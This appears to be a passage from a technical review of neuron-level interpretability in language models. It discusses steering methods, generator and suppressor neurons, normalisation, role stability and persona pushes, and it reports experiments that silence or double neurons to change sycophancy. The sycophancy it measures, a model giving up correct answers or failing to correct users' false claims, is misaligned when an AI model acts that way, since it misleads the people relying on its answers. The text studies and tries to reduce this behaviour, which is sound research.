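In NeuronLLM, doubling good neurons raised accuracy somewhat more than silencing bad ones on the two LLaMA models, and equally on Baichuan. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer advantage for promotion. Its method, AUSteer, changes single numbers in the output of an attention head or a feed-forward layer. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, each feed-forward layer outputs 4,096 of these numbers but has about 11,000 neurons. Each of the 4,096 is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, so the results apply to neurons only by analogy, and the researchers avoid calling these numbers neurons.

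AUSteer finds its units by comparing right answers with wrong ones. For each pair of answers, it checks whether the unit's value $x_i$ is higher on the right answer or on the wrong one. Let $r_i^{+}$ be the share of pairs where it is higher on the right answer and $r_i^{-}$ the share where it is lower. Units with the largest share in either direction are the most important. AUSteer then rescales up to 100 of them:

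$$x_i' = (1 + \gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{+} & \text{if } r_i^{+} > r_i^{-} \\ -\alpha\, r_i^{-} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The strength of the edit, $\alpha$, ranges from 1 to 100. On Gemma2-9B-it, editing the selected units raised average accuracy on five question sets from 78.2% to 84.0%. The same kind of edit to random units reached only 79.1%, so the selection does identify useful units.

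For the comparison, Feng and colleagues tried suppression instead. They took the least important units and shrank their values, trying many group sizes and strengths and keeping the best result for each set of questions. These are the accuracies on LLaMA2-7B-Chat:

| | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | COPA (causes and effects) | WinoGrande (ambiguous references) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.5% | 70.8% | 50.9% |
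| Suppression | 73.4% | 71.6% | 53.1% |
| Promotion | 75.6% | 82.8% | 53.3% |

Promoting useful units worked better on all three, although only the lead on COPA is large. Feng and colleagues think this is because promotion fits the way the model already operates. They cite an earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers select a word mainly by promoting it, and less by ruling out its competitors.

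The experiment is a poor test of that explanation, because the suppression arm didn't target harmful units. The least important units are those whose values are higher on right answers about half the time, so there is little reason to think they oppose the right answer. Units whose values are consistently lower on right answers count as important and go into the promotion arm. If $\alpha$ is 50 and a unit is lower on the right answer in 90% of pairs, AUSteer multiplies its value by −44, which is hard to call promotion because it reverses the value's sign.

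The strengths of the two interventions weren't comparable either. Suppression can at most remove a unit's current value, while promotion can make it dozens of times larger. Promotion can also move a unit the wrong way if its value is negative. For example, a unit with a value of −1 on right answers and −2 on wrong ones counts as higher on right answers, but multiplying −1 by 46 gives −46, far below both.

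How a model usually chooses words doesn't determine which edit works better. For example, when the only options are "yes" and "no", raising the logit of "yes" by 1 has the same effect on the choice as lowering the logit of "no" by 1.

In the same paper, amplifying a single number in one attention head raised accuracy on BoolQ from 70.5% to 74.5%, which beat steering the whole head (73.7%). Amplifying some of the other numbers lowered accuracy, so those are better candidates for suppression. A fairer comparison would silence them and double the helpful ones. NeuronLLM comes closer to this design, and its results suggest a modest advantage for amplifying the supportive units.

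### Attention heads that oppose a prompted trait

There is some evidence that parts of a model work against a trait while the model is showing it. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B system prompts, such as one saying that the model loves ravens, and then had the models continue a list of numbers. Even in this task, the prompt raised the logit of the animal's name compared with a neutral prompt, and the researchers looked for the components responsible.

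Kim and Choi found that attention heads and feed-forward layers in the middle of the network collect information about the trait at the positions of the user's question. Some later heads use this information to raise the name's logit, while others use it to lower the logit. Kim and Choi replaced the outputs of these suppressing heads with their outputs on the same text under the neutral prompt. If the heads oppose the trait, the name's logit should then rise by more than it did before.

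In Qwen, it rose to between 111% and 127% of its original shift. Replacing random heads gave 94% to 106%, so the effect is small but clear. In Llama, it rose to between 103% and 110%, which overlaps with the range for random heads and is weak evidence at best.

The study examines attention heads rather than neurons, and it measures the score of an animal's name, which is very different from a manner of responding. The swap also differs slightly from silencing, since it leaves the heads with their neutral output instead of zero. The study adds an example of promotion and suppression that depend on the same information, which matters for predicting the effect of removing a component further upstream.

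### Saturation

In NeuronLLM, silencing the good neurons of LLaMA 2-7B lowered accuracy by 42.1%, but doubling them raised it by only 14.3%. Under the simple formula, silencing and doubling a neuron change its push by equal and opposite amounts, but accuracy doesn't have to change in proportion to the push.

One reason is that accuracy has a floor. Li and colleagues varied how many neurons they altered on the commonsense questions:

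| Neurons altered | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering accuracy | −17.2% | −42.6% | −50.3% | −52.7% | −52.7% |
| Raising accuracy | +7.1% | +6.5% | +8.9% | +11.2% | +10.1% |

The unedited model got 56% right. A relative fall of 52.7% leaves it at about 27%, and random guessing would give 25%. Once the model is almost guessing, further edits can't do much visible damage, however important the neurons are. The same limit applies to the averages over the four tasks. Guessing on every question would mean a fall of about 53%, so effects of 42.1% and 44.6% could not have combined to give their sum, 86.7%.

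Gains levelled off even though accuracy had room to rise, since an increase of 11.2% brings it to only about 63%. Perhaps the model doesn't know the remaining answers, in which case strengthening its neurons wouldn't supply them.

Thresholds can also make amplification spread further than silencing. Li and colleagues found that strengthening one task's neurons sometimes improved other tasks, while weakening them mostly hurt the task itself. They suggest that an ability may be too weak for a second task to use. Strengthening the ability makes it usable, but weakening it doesn't harm the second task, which wasn't using it. They describe this as an intuition and haven't measured any such ability. If they are right, testing one edit for side effects wouldn't show that the opposite edit is safe.

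### Normalisation

The softmax function also turns equal pushes into unequal changes. Suppose a model chooses between a sycophantic and a blunt answer, and a generator contributes 1 to the gap between their logits. Silencing it lowers the gap by 1, and doubling it raises the gap by 1:

| Gap before the edit | Probability of the sycophantic answer | After silencing | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
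| 2 | 88% | 73% | 95% |
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 27% |

Silencing the neuron makes a bigger difference than doubling it when the model is already sycophantic, while doubling it makes the bigger difference when the model is blunt. The neuron's role and its push on the gap are the same in both rows.

It also matters which options a score divides the total probability among. Li and colleagues compared their score with QRNCA, an earlier method that uses the correct letter's probability among the whole vocabulary. On 300 naming questions, strengthening the neurons QRNCA picked raised the correct letter's probability by 139% on average, but it also raised the wrong letters' probability by 106%. Many of those neurons probably just make the model more likely to answer with a letter. Strengthening NeuronLLM's good neurons raised the correct letter's probability by 155% and lowered the wrong letters' by 23%.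 Similarly, in a sycophancy study, a score that uses only the probability of "Yes" could pick neurons that promote "Yes" and "No" equally.

A different kind of normalisation happens inside the model, where each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. For example, a state of (3, 4), with the trait in the first position, has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 gives a trait value of 0.60. Silencing a neuron that wrote (1, 0) leaves (2, 4), with a length of about 4.47 and a rescaled trait value of 0.45. If the length had stayed at 5, the value would have fallen to 0.40, so the rescaling undoes about a quarter of the drop.

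Rescaling can make an unrelated neuron look like a suppressor. If a neuron wrote (0, 1), silencing it leaves (3, 3), and the rescaled trait value rises from 0.6 to 0.71 even though the neuron contributed nothing to the trait.

### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also react to an edit, as the invented neuron E did when D fell silent. The heads that Kim and Choi describe might weaken the effect of silencing in this way. Suppose a generator early in the network writes 1 unit into the store, and in response the later heads add 0.8 to the trait and subtract 0.5. Silencing the generator removes both the 0.8 and the 0.5, so the trait falls by only 0.3.

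Nobody seems to have measured how much this happens with trait neurons, and the related evidence is mixed. In perturbation probing, silencing refusal neurons in Llama-3.2-3B had a larger effect than their summed contributions predicted, so the later layers made the loss worse.

Kim and Choi found that replacing only part of the store in Llama with its neutral values raised the signal for the animal's name to 143% of its original size, while replacing the whole store reduced it to 21%. A partial edit can therefore have the opposite effect to a complete one. They attribute the rise to later components that amplify the mixture of trait and neutral signals. This differs from compensation, which would bring the signal back towards its old level.

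Another experiment tested whether the model would still express the trait through other routes once the main one was removed. With digits forbidden, Qwen tended to write the name of the animal or other thing it had been told to love. Replacing the outputs of 16 heads that pass on the trait cut the share of answers containing "raven" from 9.2% to 1.3%, and the share containing "orange" from 48% to 2.9%. In those two cases, the rest of the network didn't make up for the replaced outputs. But "ice", the name the model was already most likely to write without the trait, fell only from 94.6% to 74.8%.

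Measuring compensation for a single neuron would take two runs. The first silences the neuron but holds every later component at the activations it had in the unedited model. The second silences the neuron and lets the later layers respond. If the trait falls by 1.0 in the first run and by 0.7 in the second, the later layers have restored 30% of the loss. NeuronLLM's accuracy figures come only from the second kind, so they can't distinguish a neuron that has little effect from one whose loss the rest of the network compensates for.

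## Does a neuron keep its role when the prompt, the dose or the model changes?

The label "generator" or "suppressor" comes from a neuron's average effect over a set of texts, which can hide large differences between those texts. Suppose a neuron contributes +1 to sycophancy on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half. Its average is +0.25, so it counts as a generator, but silencing it on the second half removes a push away from sycophancy.

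### Agreement between prompts

A simple measure of role stability is the share of prompts on which a neuron's contribution has its more common sign. If the contribution is positive on $K^+$ of $K$ prompts and negative on $K^-$, then

$$S_n = \frac{\max(K^+, K^-)}{K}$$

A neuron that is positive on 42 of 50 prompts has a stability of 84%. The lowest possible value is 50%. If the signs were random, stability would average about 56% over 50 prompts, because one sign usually appears slightly more often than the other.

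It's tempting to pick a threshold such as 80% and call every neuron above it stable. In a model with enough neurons, however, some will pass by luck. If the signs of Qwen3-4B's 350,208 neurons were coin flips and 50 prompts were independent, the number expected to agree on at least 40 prompts would be

$$350{,}208 \times 2 \sum_{k=40}^{50} \binom{50}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{50} \approx 8$$

The factor of 2 covers agreement on either sign. The result depends heavily on the number of prompts and the threshold:

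| Prompts | Minimum agreement | Neurons expected to pass by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 21,888 |
| 10 | 8 | 38,304 |
| 50 | 35 | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 40 | about 8 |
| 50 | 45 | about 0.0015 |

Prompts that share a template aren't independent. If 50 prompts come from five templates, and a neuron always has the same sign on all ten prompts from one template, there are only five independent observations. Agreement on 40 prompts then means agreement on four templates, and 37.5% of the neurons, or about 131,000, would reach that by chance. *Copying Before Suppression* accounts for this by resampling whole sentence templates to estimate its margins of error.

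Testing on new prompts is the best protection against chance results. A neuron whose effect had the same sign on 40 prompts by chance will match that sign on about 25 of the next 50. The head study is a good example here too. The researchers tested all 144 attention heads in a 160-million-parameter model on one set of prompts, kept 21, ranked those on another set, and then fixed the list. They measured the reported effects on further prompts with different names and templates.

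A more basic problem with stability across prompts is that a neuron can score highly just because the sign of its activation is predictable, even if it has nothing to do with the trait. A neuron's coupling is fixed, so its contribution changes sign only when its activation does. If its activation is always positive, its stability is 100% for sycophancy, for extraversion and for almost any random direction.

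Coin flips are therefore too easy a baseline to beat. A researcher should also pick random neurons from the same layers, with activations and output vectors of similar size, and compute their stability on the same prompts. If 30 of 100 matched neurons also exceed 80% stability, a candidate with 84% is unremarkable.

Stability is more informative when computed from measured effects, since those depend on the trait score and on how later layers respond. Measuring every neuron would take millions of runs, but testing 50 candidates and 50 matched neurons on 50 prompts would take only about 5,000. In perturbation probing, 47 of 50 neurons overlapped between two halves of the prompts, but this result can't replace the test because the method's ranking ignores signs.

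*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about Gemma-2-2B, shows that such controls are practical. Its author reports that small sets of neurons had large effects, and that these effects passed checks on sign and position and a comparison with random neurons. The author is less sure how far the results extend to other tasks and models.

### How much a single neuron can do at different doses

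Some researchers make much stronger edits than doubling a neuron. Liu adds many copies of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream and asks when this changes the model's behaviour without ruining its text. The number of copies, $t$, is the dose.

Because later layers rescale the residual stream, only its direction affects them. What matters is therefore how far the dose has turned the stream towards the neuron's output vector. Let $r$ be the stream before the edit. The coherence budget $B$ is the dose at which the added vector is as long as the stream itself:

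$$B = \frac{\|r\|}{\|w_{\text{out}}\|}, \qquad q = \frac{t}{B}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

The cosine measures alignment, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same direction). The formula assumes the output vector starts at right angles to the stream, which is nearly true for most neurons. Across six models, the measured alignment matched the formula's value to two decimal places.

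For example, if the stream has length 100 and the output vector has length 2, the budget is 50. A dose of 16 gives an alignment of about 0.30, a dose of 50 gives 0.71, and a dose of 75 gives 0.83, with each added copy turning the stream less than the one before.

Liu then defines the trigger as the alignment at which the behaviour flips, and the collapse ceiling as the alignment at which the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. Under the control-window law, a neuron can control a behaviour coherently exactly when the trigger is below the ceiling.

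The clearest example is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, which Liu tested on simple sums. At low doses the model adds the two numbers. It starts multiplying them at an alignment of about 0.3, and its answers start to break down near 0.75. The ceiling is about 0.84. The usable doses run from about 0.31 to 1.55 times the budget, a fivefold range. Because the answer to a sum is either right or wrong, this result doesn't depend on a judge.

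These doses are usually far above a neuron's ordinary activity. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a budget of 50, doubling the activation adds a dose of 2 and moves the alignment by only 0.04. Reaching a trigger of 0.3 would take a dose of about 16. Doubling a neuron's activation could therefore have no effect on a behaviour that a much larger dose would control.

Pushing neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts. The perturbation-probing study found that silencing 200 language neurons in the same model produced no Chinese. The two results are compatible, because silencing removes what neurons normally contribute, while a large dose shows what an output vector can do at a strength that may never occur in ordinary text. The dose test alone therefore doesn't show that neuron 347 is a generator of Chinese.

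A neuron's effect can also change sign as the dose grows. For a moderate dose, one can approximate a behaviour's score $M$ with a slope $\alpha$ and a curvature $\beta$:

$$M(t) \approx M(0) + \alpha t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

With invented values of $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dose of 1 lowers the score by 0.1, but a dose of 4 raises it by 0.8 and a dose of −4 raises it by 2.4. A researcher who tested only the dose of 1 would call the neuron a suppressor.

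A neuron that controls a behaviour can have a slope close to zero. Among 61 candidates for switching addition to multiplication, neuron 13312 ranked last by slope and first by curvature. But when Liu ranked 200 neurons in a Qwen model by curvature, pushing the high-curvature ones had no effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* found that slope-based scores identify good candidates but overestimate their effects at larger scales.

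### Testing the control-window law

Liu acknowledges that the law is close to a definition. If coherent control means that the behaviour flips before the text collapses, the trigger has to be below the ceiling. The law becomes a scientific claim only if someone can predict both thresholds before pushing the neuron.

Liu predicts the ceiling, the dose at which the text collapses, fairly well for most models. In five Qwen and Llama models, random neurons made the text collapse at an average dose of 1.37 to 1.65 times the budget, but Gemma-3-4B collapsed at only 0.31 times the budget. Nearly all of the length of Gemma's residual stream lies along a single dimension, so a comparatively small push overwhelms the other dimensions.

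The trigger is harder to predict. Liu estimates it from the kind of behaviour, at about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operation and 0.45 for refusal. One neuron in Qwen3.5-2B that makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible" has a trigger near 0.6. The trigger also varies with the neuron's layer and with how much text the model has written.

For the main test, Liu committed to predictions for 15 new neurons in five models before measuring them. The neurons came from work on safety behaviours, mainly refusal. The predicted ceilings were off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of the layers. Liu correctly predicted whether a neuron had a usable window in 11 of the 15 cases, but predicting "yes" every time would have been right in 10. The test supports the account of when text collapses but gives almost no evidence that Liu can tell in advance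 which neurons will control a behaviour.

Two of the four wrong predictions involved neurons near the end of Qwen models. These neurons had no effect at any dose that kept the output coherent, probably because too few layers remained to act on the change. The third involved a neuron in the last layer of Llama that had seemed only destructive at a standard fixed dose, but it controlled the behaviour when Liu used smaller, negative doses. In the fourth, the effect was weak and fell just short of the test's cut-off.

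The rules for counting failures are a little generous, because the law can't fail on a neuron that never changes the behaviour. Such a neuron has no trigger to compare with the ceiling, and Liu counts it as having no window rather than as a failure of the law. Liu did fix this rule in advance.

Because Gemma models have an extra rescaling step, no activation of a single neuron raised the alignment above 0.19, which is below every trigger Liu found. This doesn't rule out control by several neurons at once, which the forum post reports for Gemma-2-2B.

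A model either adds or multiplies, but a trait like sycophancy comes in degrees, so to apply the law a researcher would have to choose the judge's score at which the trait counts as switched on. The trigger would depend on that choice. The idea of a window still seems useful. DPN-LE's trait scores, for example, rose with the strength of the edit and then fell, so testing a single strength could make a good edit look useless or a weak one look harmful.

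### Pushing every neuron in a model

An online library of model personas appeared in October 2026. Its makers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons alone, up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. They sorted the 884,736 replies into personas, changed versions of the assistant, off-topic replies, normal replies and incoherent replies.

In 34,220 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic. The makers also rated the changed-assistant replies for weirdness, and 8,827 scored 6 or higher.

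These counts show that pushing one neuron can sometimes change how a model describes itself, but one question can't show that the new persona lasts. If personas turned up at random on 3.9% of pushes, about 1,300 of the 34,220 would produce one again on a second question. A much higher number would be evidence of a stable effect, especially if the model kept the same persona. Researchers would also have to ask the unedited model the question many times to learn how often it claims to be a person without a push.

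Testing each neuron in both directions is useful because a neuron that generates a persona should normally do so in only one. If both directions produce personas, the push may just be disturbing the model's usual answer. If each direction had an independent 3.9% chance of producing a persona, about 660 neurons would do so in both. Finding several thousand would suggest that pushing some neurons in either direction easily disturbs the model.

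The library can't identify generators and suppressors as defined here, because it doesn't measure what each neuron contributes to ordinary text. A persona is also different from a trait, since a model that claims to be a ship's captain may flatter its users as much as before.

The makers ran the same procedure on other models. One of them, talkie, normally answers as a person of its time, so they count an ordinary human persona as normal for it. This shows how much the labels depend on the model's starting point.

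### Does each neuron have one job?

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is hard to edit safely, because removing one function removes the others. For years, many researchers thought such neurons were typical. Their main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, once helped make that case but now disputes it.

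Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that most neurons in modern models do one understandable thing. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

A pole most likely means one side of a neuron, either the inputs that make its activation positive or those that make it negative. Neuron 9005 in Gemma-2-2B-it has one pole for comparisons and minus signs in code and another for sentences with "until". Even if each pole had a single clear job, the neuron would have two jobs, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do only one thing.

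Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers cited it as proof that networks mix unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata noticed that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while round shapes have the opposite effect. He concludes that it detects a V shape.

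He thinks many other cases come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's meaning grows by small steps. One language neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The reported share of interpretable neurons has risen sharply since 2023, but comparisons need care. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL that year. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 from the same model. The sample's margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise, but better tools or a looser standard for "one meaning" could. The writer of the blog thezvi points out that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable, because the 90% figure comes from a different and much larger model.

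The main dispute is over what counts as a single-meaning neuron. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines the term too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. Cammarata advises treating a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, because the network presumably treats them as similar. Under that rule, an inventive observer could assign a single role to almost any neuron.

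Some of his examples are more convincing than that. He found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses, which contained "pr" words when he decoded them. A fair test would be to write the description first, then have someone else use it to predict which new texts activate the neuron. Descriptions that only fit the old examples would do badly.

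Other researchers doubt that the finding would help much even if it were true. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, gives two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since researchers can identify what activates a neuron without knowing how the network uses it.

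Cammarata has answered part of the criticism. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This makes the claim more precise but doesn't settle whether such a neuron has one meaning or two. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical companion paper.

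Independent work partly supports him. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to untangle concepts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many units in another kind of replacement network are neurons the model already had. But when a narrow network learned to imitate a larger layer, about as many of the original neurons seemed to be spread over several units as had a direct counterpart. The measure used for that comparison was weak, as the study notes.

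The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes neurons with several unrelated meanings as widespread, and cautions that finding them doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. The evidence so far justifies trying to interpret neurons directly, but not assuming that a given neuron has only one role.

### One meaning can have several effects

Even if Cammarata is right about every pole, we would learn little from that about generators and suppressors. A pole's direct contribution to a trait always has the same sign, however many meanings the pole has, and the opposite pole's contribution has the opposite sign. A neuron with two clear poles can therefore be a generator on some texts and a suppressor on others, like neuron 9005.

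A clear meaning would also let a researcher predict when each pole is active. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the satisfaction of finding that a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. If that pole had a positive coupling to sycophancy, it would probably matter when users talk about their bargains and hardly at all when they ask about chemistry. A researcher who tested only prompts that don't involve shopping would miss the effect.

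The measured effect can still differ between prompts because later layers combine the neuron's output with other information. For example, a neuron might be active when the user has made a mistake. Later layers might use this signal to produce a correction if the system prompt contains instructions to be frank, but a reassuring excuse if the instructions are to be encouraging. Silencing the neuron would then make the model more sycophantic under the first prompt and less sycophantic under the second, even though the neuron represents the same thing in both cases.

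Nanda makes a similar point about combinations. A neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and knowing both labels wouldn't reveal the plan.

Under one meaning of "generator" and "suppressor", a neuron can also have different roles for different traits. If the bargain neuron's output vector were coupled positively to sycophancy and negatively to formality, the same activation would raise sycophancy and lower formality. In the task experiments, neurons chosen to help sentiment classification harmed commonsense answers, which suggests that such conflicts are a practical concern.

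### Effects that reverse during training

Training changes neurons and everything downstream of them, so a part of the model can have one effect early in training and the opposite effect later. The best evidence comes from *Copying Before Suppression*, which follows small models as they learn to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

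Early in training, the models did worse than chance at this task. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-160M preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts, even though it was steadily getting better at predicting text in general. Accuracy also fell below chance in nine more training runs with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights. Later in training, accuracy rose almost to its maximum.

To find out what had changed, the researchers replaced parts of the computation at both stages. They swapped the residual stream at the second "John" for its value in a sentence with another name there, or for a random vector of the same length. In two GPT-2 training runs they instead replaced the output of the whole first feed-forward layer with its output for a sentence without the repetition. The table gives the resulting change in the score:

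| Part replaced | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Second "John", value from another sentence | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Second "John", random vector | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First "John", random vector | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| "Mary", random vector | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| First feed-forward layer (GPT-2, two runs) | +1.12 and +1.47 | −4.08 and −4.61 |

Disrupting the state at the second "John" helps the model early on but greatly harms it at the end. The effects at the other two positions keep their signs. Larger Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, showed the same reversal. So did OLMo-1B, from another model family, although its early effect was tiny (+0.04).

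The attention heads help explain this. At the low point, a group of heads copies the repeated name into the answer. The head that later suppresses that name most is still almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". By the end of training, this share is 93%. When the researchers put only that head's final weights into the early model, the score rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value.

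So information about the repeated name is harmful at first and becomes useful once the model has a head that can act on it. The suppressing head's effect grows from almost nothing rather than reversing. The effect of a whole state or a whole layer of neurons does reverse, but the experiment can't show how many individual neurons in that layer reversed.

A neuron's measured effect on a trait could therefore flip without any change in its own weights. If later training gave a model a new suppressor that responds to an old generator, silencing the generator might raise the trait instead of lowering it. However, these reversals involved names in short sentences, which are very different from sycophancy, and they happened while the models were still learning basic skills.

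### Carrying a label over to another model

A neuron's label as a generator or suppressor can't be carried over to the neuron with the same number in a model trained from a different random starting point. Gurnee and colleagues compared activations in five such versions of GPT-2 over 100 million tokens and found a close match for only 1 to 5% of neurons. They didn't test whether matching neurons raise or lower a trait, so even a matching neuron may have a different role.

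Fine-tuning is less drastic, because the model keeps its neurons and adjusts them. In the study of DPO and toxicity, each output vector had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the same vector before training. Turning a vector by that much can change its cosine with a trait direction by about 0.14 at most, which is large compared with the typical cosine of about 0.016 between two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers. Training could therefore reverse the coupling of most neurons if it turned their vectors specifically towards or away from the trait, but nearly all couplings would keep their signs if it turned the vectors in no particular direction.

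DPO also shifted activations, which can reverse a gated neuron's role. Many neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO, but we can't tell from that drop alone how often roles reversed. A generator becomes a suppressor only if its contribution turns negative, such as by falling from 0.1 to −0.1. If its contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.3, it is still a generator.

A direct test would compare the sign of each neuron's contribution before and after fine-tuning, using the same new prompts and the same trait direction. If the fine-tuned model were given a new direction, a changed sign could come from either the neuron or the direction. The test would then silence the same neurons in both models, along with matched random ones, and count how many effects reversed. If the labels held up, a company could reuse its list of trait neurons after an update instead of repeating the search for every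 version.

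## Can a model's character be edited through these neurons?

There are three ways to change a model's character. One can alter activations while the model writes a reply, rewrite some of its weights by hand, or train it further. For a neuron, the first two can amount to the same edit, because multiplying its activation by $g$ has the same effect as multiplying its output vector by $g$:

$$(g\,a_n)\,w_{\text{out},n} = a_n\,(g\,w_{\text{out},n})$$

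Liu and colleagues silence and amplify neurons by rescaling their output vectors. In Qwen3-4B, each output vector has 2,560 numbers, so doubling the output vectors of ten neurons changes 25,600 of the model's four billion parameters.

A changed weight affects every token the model processes, including the user's, until someone restores the original value. An activation edit is easier to limit to certain conversations, or even to one word. Training changes many weights at once and doesn't require knowing what the neurons do, but it needs examples of the desired behaviour.

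### What a successful edit has to show

A successful edit changes how the model writes in ordinary answers and keeps those answers readable. Standard tests can fail to detect unreadable text. In *Steering at the Source*, adding a persona vector changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by at most 0.5% for five of six personas, even at strengths that ruined the text. With a humour vector, Qwen2.5-7B's coherence fell from 78 out of 100 to 46 at a strength of 1 and 11 at a strength of 1.5, and at 2.5 the model mostly repeated the word "like".

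Silencing generators should move the trait in the opposite direction from silencing suppressors, so a researcher has to edit the two groups separately. The DPN-LE and NPTI experiments didn't do this. Silencing other neurons in the same layers with similar activity should affect the trait much less.

An edit should change other traits and abilities little, and this needs checking at more than one strength. Liu and colleagues added a direction that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese. At moderate strengths, it increased the model's preference for refusing harmful requests, but at a higher strength it cut that preference by about half.

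The effect also has to last through a conversation. Users object, change the subject and come back, and the model's earlier replies become part of its input. An edit that works on the first reply could fade or reverse after the next message.

### Silencing twenty neurons

Liu and colleagues made Qwen3.5-2B less sycophantic by silencing 20 of its roughly 147,000 neurons. They tested the model on 30 factual questions it had answered correctly, responding to each answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong alternative. The unedited model gave in on 11 questions, and the edited model gave in on none. For example, the unedited model apologised for saying that humans have 46 chromosomes and changed its answer to 48, while the edited model replied that it was absolutely sure about 46.

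This is a real change in free text, and it persists after an objection. But the test is small. No failures in 30 tries is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, and each conversation ended after one objection. In Qwen3-4B, silencing 50 neurons cut the rate from 60% to 16.7%, and the edited model still hedged its answers.

The edit also removed a useful behavior, correcting users' false claims. In a second test, the user opens with a false claim based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The unedited 2B model corrected 51.5% of 200 such claims, but with ten neurons silenced it corrected none.

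In a smaller version of this test, on 16 prompts, the number of corrections fell from 14 to 9 after two neurons and to 4 after five, then stayed at 4. But when the researchers repeated the test on five random sets of eight of these prompts, they found no corrections in any set after five neurons. A random set of eight should leave out all four prompts that still produced corrections only about 4% of the time, so getting this result in all five sets suggests that the runs differed in some other way.

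In some models, the same kind of edit changes no answers. Silencing 200 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B shrank the gap between "No" and "Yes" by 30%, but the model still corrected all 16 false statements.

### What role do these neurons have?

Suppose we count both failing to correct a false claim and giving up a right answer as sycophancy. The measured effect of the silenced neurons in Qwen3.5-2B then has opposite signs in the two tests:

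| Test | Sycophancy, unedited | Sycophancy, silenced | Measured effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User opens with a false claim (10 neurons) | 48.5% | 100% | −51.5 points | suppressors |
| User objects to a right answer (20 neurons) | 36.7% | 0% | +36.7 points | generators |

The average of the two tests, −7.4 points, would hide both of these large effects.

Liu and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that the neurons make the model second-guess, which leads it to correct a falsehood in the user's first message but to give in when it has just given a right answer. On this account, the neurons are generators of second-guessing in both tests, and their effect on sycophancy depends on who was right to begin with.

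A simpler explanation is that silencing these neurons, which the researchers chose because they affect the choice between "No" and "Yes", favours "Yes". By saying "Yes", the model agrees with a falsehood when the user says that London is the capital of France, but defends the right answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" The edited model's replies fit this explanation well. Its answer about London began with "Yes, that is correct" and went on to name Paris, while its answer to the objection began with "Yes, I am absolutely sure". If replies like the one about London count as failures to correct the user, the fall to 0% overstates how much the model's answers changed.

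The simpler explanation fits the larger model less well. Qwen3-4B gave in less often after the edit, but it never replied with the blunt "Yes, I am sure" that the 2B model gave.

Rewording the objection would help decide between the two explanations. If the user asks "Isn't it 48?", "Yes" means giving in. Silencing neurons that produce second-guessing should still make the model keep its answer, whereas silencing neurons that favour "No" should make it give in more often. The published tests use only "Are you sure?"

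### Doubling ten neurons

Because silencing the neurons destroyed corrections, Liu and colleagues also tried doubling ten of them. These are the shares of false claims that each model corrected:

| Model | Prompts | Unedited | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 used to find the neurons | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50 new ones | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 200 from TruthfulQA | 49% | 63% |
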